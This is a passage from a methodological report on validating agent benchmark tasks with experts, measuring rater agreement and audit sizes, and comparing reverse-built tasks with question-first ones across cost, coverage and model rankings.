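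## Having experts validate the tasks

Automatic checks can show that a task has an answer within the agent's reach, but not that anyone would want it. They can also miss a wrong answer if the generator and the test agents misread a record in the same way. People who do the job can notice both problems, if the builder asks them the right questions. There are four to ask, here with invented examples from Deniz's help desk:

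| Question | How to find out | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | An expert works out an answer and compares it with the ground truth | The ground truth leaves out a ticket |
| Is the task clear? | Two experts each write down what they think it requires | One reads "my tickets" as tickets raised, the other as tickets handled |
| Is it realistic? | An expert judges whether a colleague would ask it | Deniz asks for the tickets with odd numbers |
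| Does it matter in the job? | An expert estimates how often such work comes up and what a mistake would cost | Deniz asks for the exact title of a ticket closed years ago |

A task can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. People are often vague at work, so an expert may find "Which urgent issues am I involved with?" very realistic even though it has two defensible answers. A request for leave is realistic and clear, but it is a poor test of whether an agent can do an HR specialist's job. If experts give only one overall rating, the builder can't tell which question they were answering.

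### Solving a task before seeing its answer

Suppose the ground truth for Deniz's "involved with" question lists only T-22, which Deniz is handling, and omits T-14, which Deniz raised. An expert who reads the task and its answer together opens T-22, confirms that it is urgent and that Deniz is handling it, and approves the task, because nothing in the task or answer mentions T-14. An expert who has only the question searches the log and finds both tickets, so the mismatch appears when the builder reveals the ground truth.

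Attempting a task also exposes practical obstacles, such as a tool that rejects a search by a single employee ID, but only if the expert uses the agent's tools and the persona's account. An expert who opens the whole log in a spreadsheet won't encounter them.

An expert attempting a task may also fill in missing information without realizing it. For example, an experienced IT engineer may know that "urgent" means the top priority level and not notice that the task never defines it. Solvers should therefore write down anything they had to assume.

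*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of insurance claim decisions, has a good example of a blind check. Its experts received the complete claim files and the rules for deciding claims and calculating payouts, but not the benchmark's decisions, reasons or amounts. They reviewed about 10% of the case families, including the basic case and all variants in each sampled family.

Annotators for the business-case benchmark in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) see the material in stages. They first judge the question and an expert's reference solution, then write at least three grading criteria of their own before seeing and grading a model's answer. They see the automated scores last. This order keeps the model's answer from influencing their criteria. But because they see the reference solution at the start, the procedure doesn't test whether they would have reached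 it themselves.

### What EnterpriseBench's experts did

Vishwakarma and colleagues recruited ten experts by circulating a Microsoft Form inside their organization. Respondents needed a job title that matched a role in the benchmark. The published list has two people each from engineering, sales, HR and finance, plus an IT engineer and a technical assistant. They range from a 23-year-old finance associate to a 40-year-old head of HR.

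The study went as follows:

1. Participants selected their department and role.
2. They spent about 15 minutes on the instructions and on judging the simulated company, including its hierarchy and access rules. They also answered questions that tested whether they understood the set-up.
3. They received tasks for their own role, with about ten minutes for each, and tried to find the answer or make the change in the sandbox.
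4. They rated each task's realism on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". The form required a reason for any rating of "neutral" or below.
5. The team used the scores to filter the tasks. It kept 80% as correct, realistic and suited to enterprise use, and discarded the rest.

Having people attempt the tasks before rating them is the best feature of this design. The 20% rejection rate is also informative because those tasks had already been through the automatic validation loop.

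The 80% is harder to interpret because the only scores the paper describes are realism ratings, and none of the five options' definitions refers to the answer. For example, "Realistic" means that the organization largely resembles a real one and that employees might typically make such requests. Vishwakarma and colleagues write that the attempts helped to assess correctness, but they don't explain how a wrong ground truth led to a rejection. If only the realism score counted, an expert who found T-14 and T-22 could still have approved a task whose ground truth was only T-22.

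The paper doesn't report ratings for individual tasks or agreement between raters. It also doesn't say how many tasks the raters judged, how many raters judged each task, or what score a task needed to be kept. The participant list has only two people in each field, which suggests that few tasks could have had more than two qualified raters.

The raters' independence is also doubtful. Ten experts helped design the sandbox and the goal templates, and ten took part in the study. They were probably the same people, because a single table of ten covers both sandbox simulation and task validation, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Someone who helped write "Send an email about Performance Management" already knows what it means and is likely to find it realistic. A rater from another company could better judge whether the task is clear and realistic.

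The 80% is therefore the share of tasks that a small group of insiders found acceptable, not an estimate of how many ground truths are right.

### What a human score of 70% means

In a separate test, people did the tasks in the agent's place. They reached 70% accuracy and took 8 minutes 30 seconds per task on average, while agents took 50 seconds. A different set of experts judged the results. Vishwakarma and colleagues averaged three annotators' scores but don't give the number of participants or tasks.

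They present the 70% as the level that agents have yet to reach. But it also means that people failed 30% of the time, and there are three possible reasons: they made mistakes, the tasks were hard, or the tasks were faulty. A simple model shows how little the total reveals. Suppose that everyone fails a faulty task and that people fail sound tasks at a rate *e*. If *f* is the faulty share, then

0.70 = (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)

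Very different combinations fit. The last column below assumes that two people attempt every task and that their failures on sound tasks are independent.

| Faulty tasks (*f*) | Failures on sound tasks (*e*) | Tasks that both people fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 22% | 14% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |

A second attempt by another person would therefore narrow the possibilities a good deal. Both people would also fail hard tasks, so someone would still have to read the cases where both failed, but that list is much shorter than the whole benchmark.

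The sandbox was unfamiliar and contained thousands of records, so ordinary mistakes must account for part of the 30%. Long tasks probably account for some of it too, though the paper doesn't break down the human scores by number of subtasks. Faulty tasks are the most likely explanation for the results in the sales department, where even agents with the correct plan did badly. If people also failed most of the sales tasks, the tasks would almost certainly be faulty, but the paper doesn't break down the human scores by department either.

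The expert study makes the 30% more puzzling. If its raters could solve the tasks they approved, other people should have solved most of them too. Either the raters approved tasks they hadn't solved, or the people in the second test were less suited to the work.

The faulty share could be higher than 30%. The judges may have relied on their own view of a good result, in which case a person could pass a task whose stored ground truth is wrong. Agents could also score above 70%, because they can succeed at sound tasks where people made mistakes.

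In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single parts of a user interface, three annotators each completed all 278 tasks in a sample. They had two recorded passes at each task, and the tasks were far narrower than office work, so EnterpriseBench shouldn't be expected to match that score. Still, a perfect score shows that every task in the sample can be solved, which a score of 70% can't show.

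### Panels, solvers and workflow families

Four other benchmarks organize their reviews in different ways.

| Benchmark | Reviewers | What they do | After an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | Four experts, separate from the 20 authors | Review the description, difficulty and set-up | Revise and vote again |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Two people, then several AI agents | Carry out the whole task | Revise or remove |
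| SaaS-Bench | Experts in the field | Score the task, then carry it out | Revise or remove |
| ERP-Bench | Ten practitioners | Review early examples of each type of work | Repair the shared specification |

**A unanimous panel.** *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents 138 long tasks in areas such as game development and research. All four reviewers must approve a task before it enters the benchmark, which makes faults less likely to get through. If each reviewer independently notices a given fault half the time, all four miss it 6% of the time. If only three approvals were required, the fault would get through 31% of the time.

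Requiring unanimity causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, unanimity sends back 34% of them, while the three-approval rule sends back 5%. The higher rate is reasonable for long tasks that took experts a lot of work to write, because revising one takes less work than replacing it. For short generated tasks, dropping the doubtful ones usually takes less work than revising them.

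Final unanimity doesn't show how reliable the reviewers are, because the process continues until they agree. Measuring their reliability would require their first, independent votes. The benchmark's kappa (an agreement score) of 0.93 doesn't measure it either, because it compares human and model grades of agents' work on 50 tasks rather than reviewers' opinions about whether the tasks are sound.

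*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. For each task, a coding agent first writes tests of the scoring rules. Two people then independently complete the task to check that it is solvable as written and that the scoring rewards the right things. Finally, several leading AI agents attempt it, and the team reads their runs for solutions that the task's author didn't foresee.

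This is the strongest of the four designs for finding faulty tasks and faulty scoring. It is weaker on realism because about 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, manuals and practice with the software. A trained annotator can show that a task is solvable, but a working accountant is a better judge of whether accountants actually do that task. The design is also labor-intensive. At 1.6 hours per attempt, two attempts at each of 108 tasks would take roughly 350 hours.

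**A form for the person who does the task.** SaaS-Bench's last two stages separate judging a task from doing it. Experts first read the task and score it from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including how much professional knowledge it needs and whether its steps depend on each other. Experts then carry out the task, run the verifier and answer nine yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- **Alignment:** Does the verifier check everything that the description requires, and nothing else? Are the values it expects grounded in the description? Do both cover the same applications and operations?
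- **Attribution:** If the verifier reports a failure, could the description be at fault, or the application? Was the expert's own work coherent?
- **Clarity:** Is the required outcome clear? Are the names, dates and amounts unambiguous? Does the description avoid button labels that may not match the screen?

The attribution questions separate failures caused by the solver from those caused by the task, which EnterpriseBench's 70% doesn't do. But they apply only when the verifier reports a failure, so an undeserved pass gets less scrutiny. The experts also have access to the verifier and task files, so this isn't a blind test. Still, Shi and colleagues had humans attempt every task, which makes it easier to believe that the agents' low scores reflect the agents' ability rather than flaws in the tasks. The best model in their 2026 results fully completed 3.8% of the tasks.

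**Review by workflow family.** Rana and Ivanov's experts spent 20 hours reviewing ERP-Bench, or about 40 minutes for each of its 29 workflow patterns. Spread across individual tasks, the same time would have allowed only four minutes each. Reviewing by family makes sense for ERP-Bench because every task in a family comes from the same specification. It isn't as reliable for EnterpriseBench, because a language model rewords each template and someone has to check the finished wording.

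### Measuring agreement between experts

Two raters who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never reject the same task. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of tasks on which they agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each approves, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

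A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Two experts who each keep 80% of tasks at random will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Here are three invented pairs of raters with 100 tasks each:

| Both keep | Only one keeps | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

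The first and last pairs of raters both agree on 90% of the tasks. The raters in the first pair reject mostly the same tasks, while those in the last pair reject five each, with no overlap. (The kappas assume that both raters in a pair reject the same number of tasks.) A builder should publish these rejection counts, since neither percentage agreement nor kappa is enough alone.

In *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of experts agreed on 91.5% and 91.3% of their judgements, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. Agreement expected by chance was therefore 52% to 55%, so the two labels must have been fairly evenly balanced. At EnterpriseBench's 80% keep rate, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.73. This makes kappas hard to compare between benchmarks with different rejection rates.

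One remedy is to balance the sample. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had two of its authors label 100 generated workflows, half passed by a model judge and half failed, without knowing the judge's verdicts. Only 22 workflows had labels from both authors, who agreed on 20 of them (91%). One more disagreement would have lowered that to 86%. A balanced sample exaggerates how common failures are, so the builder has to reweight it before estimating a rejection rate.

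### How many hours it takes

Suppose a builder wants 500 finished tasks, experts keep 80% of the tasks they judge, and judging each task takes ten minutes. The experts then have to judge 500 / 0.8 = 625 tasks, which takes about 104 hours.

| Plan | Judgements | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per task | 625 | 104 |
| Three ratings for the first three tasks from each of 50 templates, one for the rest | 925 | 154 |
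| Two ratings, and a third when they disagree (15% of tasks) | 1,344 | 224 |
| Three ratings per task | 1,875 | 312 |

The number of templates and the 15% are invented. With ten experts, the shortest plan takes each of them about 10 hours and the longest about 31. If only 45% of tasks survived, as in SaaS-Bench, the experts would have to judge 1,111 tasks, which would take 185 hours in total with one rating per task and 556 with three. Running the automatic checks first saves much of this time by removing tasks that nobody needs to read.

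Adding a third rating only when the first two disagree is probably the best plan. It gives every task two independent attempts and takes 88 fewer hours than rating every task three times. It can't catch a mistake that both raters make, but a third rater might well have made it too.

A random audit of the finished benchmark takes much less work than a full review, but a small audit can miss a substantial defect rate. If the true defect rate is *d*, the chance that auditors check 60 tasks and find no defects is (1 − *d*)⁶⁰, which is still 5% when *d* is 4.9%. A clean audit of 60 tasks is therefore compatible with a defect rate of about 5%, or 25 tasks in a benchmark of 500. Lowering that limit to 2% takes a clean audit of about 150 tasks, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the auditors find three defects among the 60, the rate could be as high as 12%.

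These limits cover only the defects that auditors can recognize. If auditors notice half of the defects, the true defect rate could still be nearly 10% when an audit of 60 tasks finds none. The sample also has to be random and drawn after the last edits, because a task edited after the audit is effectively a new one.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows why it helps to report such an audit by category. The benchmark tests multi-stage analysis, and agents must recognize when they shouldn't go ahead. Blinded experts confirmed 39 of 40 "no-go" labels but only 16 of 20 "go" labels, a difference that an overall figure of 55 out of 60 would have hidden. With only 20 "go" cases, the true rate of disagreement on those labels could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. None of the five disagreements led to a changed label, but an appendix lists them all, so readers can judge whether the experts or the original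 labels were right.

### What experts miss

Experts tend to concentrate on the task and its answer, so they can miss faults in the verifier. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 bug-repair problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 of those 500, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

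That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. But it comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 still had faults after three reviews.

In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A reviewer who compares the tests with the original fix will see that they match, but the fault shows up when someone fixes the bug another way and fails the tests. In another problem, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check.

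Reviewers can find such faults if the builder trains them to look. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each one, forming their own judgement before they saw the automated analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200. The engineers were especially good at spotting tests that check too little, naming this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag may contain further faults.

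Models also find defects that people miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used an automated audit to find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark that people had already reviewed. Some of the defects made tasks unsolvable, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all 12. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, so 500 similar tasks would cost about $150. At that price there is little reason to skip the audit, though experts still have to check the findings.

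Expert validation can also miss shortcuts, because an honest expert does the work and doesn't try to cheat. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit. An expert who follows the instructions will plan a walking route and pass without discovering the problem, so someone has to submit wrong results on purpose to find it.

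### A protocol for the review

For tasks like EnterpriseBench's, these lessons lead to the following procedure:

1. **Choose the raters.** Assign at least two people who do the job to each task. They shouldn't have written its template or helped to build the sandbox, and at least some should come from another company.
2. **Have them solve it blind.** Each rater gets the task, the persona's account and the agent's tools, but not the ground truth or the other rater's work. "This can't be done" and "I need to ask what this means" must be permitted answers. The rater records the result, the records used, the time taken and any assumptions.
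3. **Collect the ratings.** Before seeing the ground truth, the rater scores clarity, realism and importance separately and gives a reason for every score, including the high ones.
4. **Reveal the ground truth.** If it differs from the rater's answer, the rater decides whether the cause was a slip, a wrong ground truth, a second defensible answer or an obstacle in the sandbox. A slip counts against the rater and not the task.
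5. **Test the verifier.** The builder runs it on the rater's result, on a correct result that someone reached by another route and on a deliberately wrong one.
6. **Settle disagreements.** A third rater solves the task blind before anyone discusses it. If two careful people still defend different answers, the builder rewrites the task or drops it.
7. **Review repairs again.** A new rater solves every repaired task from the beginning, since the earlier ones already know the answer. The builder also reruns the automatic checks.
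8. **Publish the record.** This includes the number of tasks judged, the ratings per task, the first-round counts of agreement and rejection, the reasons for rejection, and the human scores by department and length. It should also state who the raters were and whether they had any part in building the benchmark.

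## How the method compares with writing the question first

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no experiment that directly compares the two directions on agent benchmarks. Such an experiment would give two teams the same company records, have one write its questions first and the other work backward from the records, and test both sets of tasks. The closest evidence comes from work on training data, other kinds of reversal, and question-and-answer tests without tools. It suggests that generated tasks are much cheaper and can exercise more combinations of tools. The case for writing questions first rests mainly on an argument about what records leave out.

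### Results from training

The best controlled comparison comes from OS-Genesis, the pipeline that explores apps and websites before any task exists. Sun and colleagues trained the same models on its data and on "task-driven" data, for which GPT-4o looked at an app's opening screen and some example tasks, wrote instructions and tried to carry them out. Both sets had 1,000 trajectories. A larger set of 1,500 added "self-instruction", in which GPT-4o wrote further tasks for itself. These are the trained agents' success rates on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps:

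| Model | No extra training | Task-driven | With self-instruction | Reverse-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 0.00% | 4.02% | 7.14% | 15.18% |
| InternVL2-8B | 2.23% | 4.46% | 5.36% | 16.96% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.89% | 6.25% | 9.82% | 17.41% |

On WebArena's websites, training on the reverse-built data also gave the best results for all three models, but by a smaller margin. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 10.79%, compared with 7.05% after task-driven training and 7.47% with no extra training. These percentages fit a set of 241 tasks, so the agent solved 26 tasks instead of 17 or 18. Chance could explain a gap of that size for one model, but is less likely to explain a lead for all three.

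When GPT-4o carried out 500 human-written instructions, agents trained on the results also did worse than agents trained on an equal amount of reverse-built data. Sun and colleagues suggest that tasks written in advance sometimes don't fit the state of the app. Agents trained on full human demonstrations did best, and agents trained on reverse-built data reached a little over 80% of that average success rate.

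None of this shows that reverse-built tasks would make a valid benchmark. Sun and colleagues tested the agents on other people's benchmarks, not on the generated tasks. Training can also leave out most of the tasks a pipeline generates. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 6,078 command-line tasks in *FACET*, and a model succeeded on 1,270. Training on 1,200 of those successful runs raised Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 40.82% to 47.57%. The failed runs, about 4,800 of them, were left out, so it didn't matter for training whether those tasks were hard or broken, but in a benchmark every one of those failures would count against the agent.

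The gain may also depend on exploration, which EnterpriseBench's method doesn't include. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the gain to app functions that task-driven methods overlook. A builder who only reads existing records has no comparable way to discover those functions.

### Validity

The argument for working in reverse is that a task should be grounded if its answer is already on file. Hand-written tasks can be faulty, as with τ²-bench, where 8 of the 50 airline tasks needed substantial corrections. But no measurement found so far isolates how starting from the record rather than the question affects a task's validity.

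The nearest is an experiment on the order in which a model writes the parts of a task. Shi and colleagues took 100 combinations of a scenario and a set of agent skills, and generated a task from each in three ways:

| Order of writing | Tasks that reached validation | Valid at first attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, verifier | 99 | 46 | 46.5% |
| Instruction, verifier, solution | 91 | 22 | 24.2% |
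| All in one call | 96 | 36 | 37.5% |

Eighty-eight combinations reached validation under all three methods: writing the solution first, writing the verifier first, and using a single call. Writing the solution first succeeded on 29 combinations where writing the verifier first failed, and failed on 9 where writing the verifier first succeeded. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. Writing the solution first also did better than a single call (27 to 18), but that difference could be due to chance.

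*FACET* labels the verifier-before-solution order "Reverse", but the instruction comes first in that order too, so the result isn't direct evidence about reverse task synthesis. It does support running a solution before writing the test for it, which EnterpriseBench's published procedure doesn't do. But "valid" in this experiment means that the verifier rejects the starting state and accepts the reference solution, and a model that has seen the solution can easily write a verifier to match it, including its mistakes.

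### Coverage of tool combinations

TASTE, the pipeline that makes service-desk tasks from sequences of tool names, offers the clearest measurements of coverage. Authors of τ-bench-style tasks usually write a customer's situation first and then work out which tools it needs, so nobody checks which combinations of tools the set leaves out. *A Matter of TASTE* describes the opposite order:

1. Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each tool sequence in the original tasks could solve a realistic request. These judgements give a sampling program its first counts.
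2. The sampler proposes new sequences, choosing each tool according to the two before it. Gemini judges every proposal and marks the tools that make it implausible. This goes on for 3,000 attempts.
3. The trained sampler draws 2,000 distinct sequences of up to 15 calls.
4. A clustering program groups similar sequences and picks the most central one from each group, with as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks.
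5. A model writes a customer request and database records around each chosen sequence.

The sampler is a "contrastive" n-gram model, which means that it learns from bad sequences as well as good ones. Let *C*⁺(*c*, *t*) be the number of times that tool *t* followed the two-tool context *c* in plausible sequences, *C*⁺(*c*) the total for that context, and *N* the number of tools. Then

*S*⁺ = (*C*⁺(*c*, *t*) + 0.1) / (*C*⁺(*c*) + 0.1*N*)

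*S*⁻ is the same fraction for implausible sequences, and the chance of choosing *t* next is proportional to

(*S*⁺ / *S*⁻)<sup>*T*</sup>

where *T* starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. Suppose that there are ten tools and that an agent has just looked up a reservation and cancelled it. In ten plausible sequences, the next step was a voucher six times and a flight change never. In ten implausible ones, it was a voucher once and a flight change seven times. (These counts are invented.) The ratio is 6.1/1.1, or about 5.5, for the voucher and 0.1/7.1, or about 0.014, for the flight change. With *T* at 1, the sampler is about 390 times as likely to choose the voucher.

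The clustering measures the distance between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other. Replacing one search tool with another adds 0.33 to the distance, replacing it with an unrelated tool that also only reads data adds 0.66, and replacing it with one that changes data adds 1. Adding or removing a tool also adds 1. Two bookings that differ only in the kind of flight search therefore stay close together.

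The new tasks cover more combinations than the corrected τ²-bench tasks in all three domains:

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in each set | 50 | 114 | 114 |
| Distinct tool sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
| Average number of calls | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Average edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Share of unique tool combinations | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |

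Edit distance rose by 124% for the airline tasks, but this is weaker evidence than the last row because longer sequences have more places to differ. Per call, the distance fell from 1.32 to 0.74. The last row shows that the share of unique combinations rose by 111% for the airline tasks, even though longer sequences usually repeat more combinations.

Training also raised the share of airline tool sequences judged plausible from 6.7%, when tools were drawn at random, to 86.7%. Random drawing is an easy baseline to beat, and a model judged plausibility in both training and evaluation. The rise therefore shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences that a model rates as plausible, which may differ from what customers request. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 30 sequences.

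Prompting a strong model is a fairer comparison. GPT-6 Luna wrote 100 airline sequences, of which 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from the trained sampler. The share of unique combinations was 0.49 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.84 for the sampler, though GPT-6 Luna spread its choices slightly more evenly over the individual tools. Nobody checked whether the sequences in either set were plausible.

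A benchmark can cover many tool combinations without covering the job. These measures give a rare sequence of seven calls the same weight as a request that a service desk gets every morning, and none of them would show that a whole category of requests is missing.

### Difficulty and apparent quality

Generated questions can be easier for models than human-written ones, even when researchers often prefer them. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on counting and arithmetic). One of the three judged 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the new DROP questions valid. In a separate study, 16 language researchers often preferred the generated material to the originals. But five models all scored higher on the generated questions that had passed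 a validity check than on the originals, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by up to 14 points on CondaQA.

Ratings by language models have the same weakness. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave generated science benchmarks higher average scores than human-curated ones in every field. Both models had also generated some of those benchmarks, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias toward model-written tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used model judges to rate how well a task's expected behaviour fits its description. The hand-made airline tasks of τ³-bench scored 3.50 or 4.54 out of 10, depending on the judge, broadly the same as tasks written by very small models. One reason is that the generated tasks describe each step, while τ³-bench usually specifies only the outcome (such as whether a cancellation goes through),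 which is all a verifier needs.

Generated tasks don't have to be easy, because builders can make them harder on purpose, as TASTE does. Hitting a chosen level of difficulty is harder. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had five leading agents write tasks that a particular model should solve between 12.5% and 75% of the time, and between 75% and 85% of the tasks they delivered fell outside that range. Builders still have to measure difficulty by running agents on the tasks, whether they start from existing records or from the question.

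### What expert hours buy

Reported effort varies greatly, but the figures don't all cover the same work. Rana and Ivanov put the effort behind TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, at roughly 3,000 person-hours. *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,150 expert-curated office tasks that took more than 160 contributors about four months.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Tasks | Reported effort | Per task |
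|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseBench | Records and goal templates | 500 | About 11 hours of generation | 80 seconds |
| TASTE's tasks | Tool sequences | 278 | $725 | $2.61 |
| Finch | Versions of real files | 172 | Over 700 expert hours | 4 hours |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Experts' scenarios | 1,150 | About $115,000 | $100 |
| TheAgentCompany | A simulated company | 175 | Roughly 3,000 hours | 17 hours |

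The first two figures leave out a lot. EnterpriseBench's figure excludes the work of its ten experts, and TASTE's excludes the work of building the environments, tools and policies it reused from τ²-bench. Finch starts from existing files but is still expensive, because experts do most of the work. The amount of expert labour explains these differences better than whether a benchmark starts from records or from the question.

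Expert review narrows the cost gap further. Suppose two experts each spend ten minutes reviewing a generated task, at an invented wage of $60 an hour, and 80% of tasks pass. A finished task then costs (2.61 + 20) / 0.8, or about $28. That is still less than a third of $100, up from about one thirty-eighth without review.

For their $100, Malay and colleagues got a question and an answer, plus a step-by-step plan for each task and database queries to check the result. Annotators wrote the plan and the queries, and carried out the plan in the sandbox. The queries check an average of 5.3 conditions per task, and 44 in one task. Reviewers then checked that the task was feasible, clear and correctly graded. Most importantly for this comparison, annotators added tables and records when they thought of a good question that the existing data couldn't answer.

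When Malay and colleagues gave the plans to three of the weaker models, success rates rose by 14 to 35 percentage points on customer service, IT and HR tasks, and every model improved in every department. On EnterpriseBench's sales tasks, supplying the plan made no difference. The hours of work don't guarantee realistic tasks, however. All the contributors had degrees in engineering, computer science or a related field, which is unusual for HR specialists, although subject experts also took part.

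### What records leave out

The main objection to working in reverse is that it limits the benchmark to work for which the company has already written down the answer. Deniz's help-desk log can support a question about who is handling a ticket, but not one about a fault that nobody has reported, and it gives no correct answer to "Should we replace the VPN or keep patching it?" The benchmark will therefore include too few requests with missing information, decisions that call for judgement and tasks without a precedent.

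An invented example shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose that 70% of Deniz's requests have an answer on file, 20% lack a necessary fact and 10% need judgement, and that an agent handles 80%, 30% and 40% of them correctly:

| Task set | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The actual job | 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 | 66% |
| Only requests with an answer on file | 80 | 80% |
| The same, with 5% lacking a fact | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 30 | 77.5% |

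The real shares are unknown. EnterpriseBench's tasks are 65% searches and EntWorld's are mostly information retrieval, which fits the objection, but these proportions don't measure what employees need. Someone with a log of real requests could find the real shares by counting how many the company's records answer.

The usual reply is to add unanswerable tasks, but the last row of the example shows that a few of them barely change the score. EnterpriseBench's 25 also don't test for missing information, because the answer exists and the employee merely lacks permission to see it. A better method is to take a finished task such as "Who is handling T-22?", remove the name from the log and from every email that repeats it, and change the correct response to "The records don't say." Testing an agent on both versions shows whether it can tell them apart.

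Expert-written goals help only if the builder acts on the ones the records can't support. An expert may well propose recruiting tasks, but a pipeline that needs matching records will skip them if there are none. The builder should count the unmatched goals, then add records for them, as the EnterpriseOps-Gym annotators did. The part of the benchmark built this way is question-first.

Mixed pipelines handle missing data better. Anchor, for example, generates records to suit the expert's workflow, so the expert isn't limited to what a company happened to file. But its formal rules exclude tacit judgement, so it addresses only the problem of missing records.

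Question-first benchmarks have a similar gap, because their writers also prefer work that a program can grade. Malay and colleagues require every task to have a unique final state, which rules out most decisions on which good professionals would differ. Only 30 of their 1,150 tasks (2.6%) are impossible to complete. Those 30 involve more kinds of obstacle than EnterpriseBench's refusals, since the cause may be a missing tool, a policy or an unavailable resource. The best model in the early 2026 results correctly declined them only 53.9% of the time. Experts can write tasks that involve missing information and judgement, but they have to choose to do so.

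### Whether both kinds of benchmark rank models alike

A benchmark with unrealistic or easy tasks could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. Researchers usually test this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

The results for question-and-answer tests are mixed. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions from documents on seven subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Ranked by average score, eight models came out in the same order on both tests. But across the 56 subject-model pairs, the Pearson correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38, so the generated test was much less reliable for any one subject. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) recreated MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from textbooks.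 The new test had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original.

Gill and colleagues found that their generated version of CondaQA didn't preserve the ranking of five models. The published accuracies give a correlation of −0.30, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. On DROP, the same method and models give a correlation of 1. Preserving the ranking on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method will preserve it on another.

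None of these tests involves agents, and the search found no direct test that does. The scores in *A Matter of TASTE* allow a rough calculation, because the same agents attempted the corrected τ²-bench tasks and the generated ones. These are the rank correlations for the five agents that worked with both simulated customers:

| Domain | Old and new tasks, Gemini 3 Flash as customer | Old and new tasks, GPT-5.2 as customer | Old tasks only, one customer against the other |
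|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Retail | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Telecom | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The last column shows how much the order changes when the tasks stay the same. Four of the six comparisons between old and new tasks show about that much change or less. The other two show much more, and both used Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. With only five agents, a couple of near-ties can change a correlation a lot, and the new tasks are also longer and deliberately harder, so the table can't isolate the effect of reversing the direction. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that the ranking will stay the same.

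### Whether a generator favours its own family

A model that writes a benchmark may write questions that favour it. *Silencer* (2025) measured this self-bias on two kinds of task and found averages of 0.103 and 0.058 in favour of the generator. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that every model ranked itself first in machine translation. Writing the test and grading it both contributed to the bias, which was larger when the two were combined than with either alone. More varied source texts reduced it somewhat.

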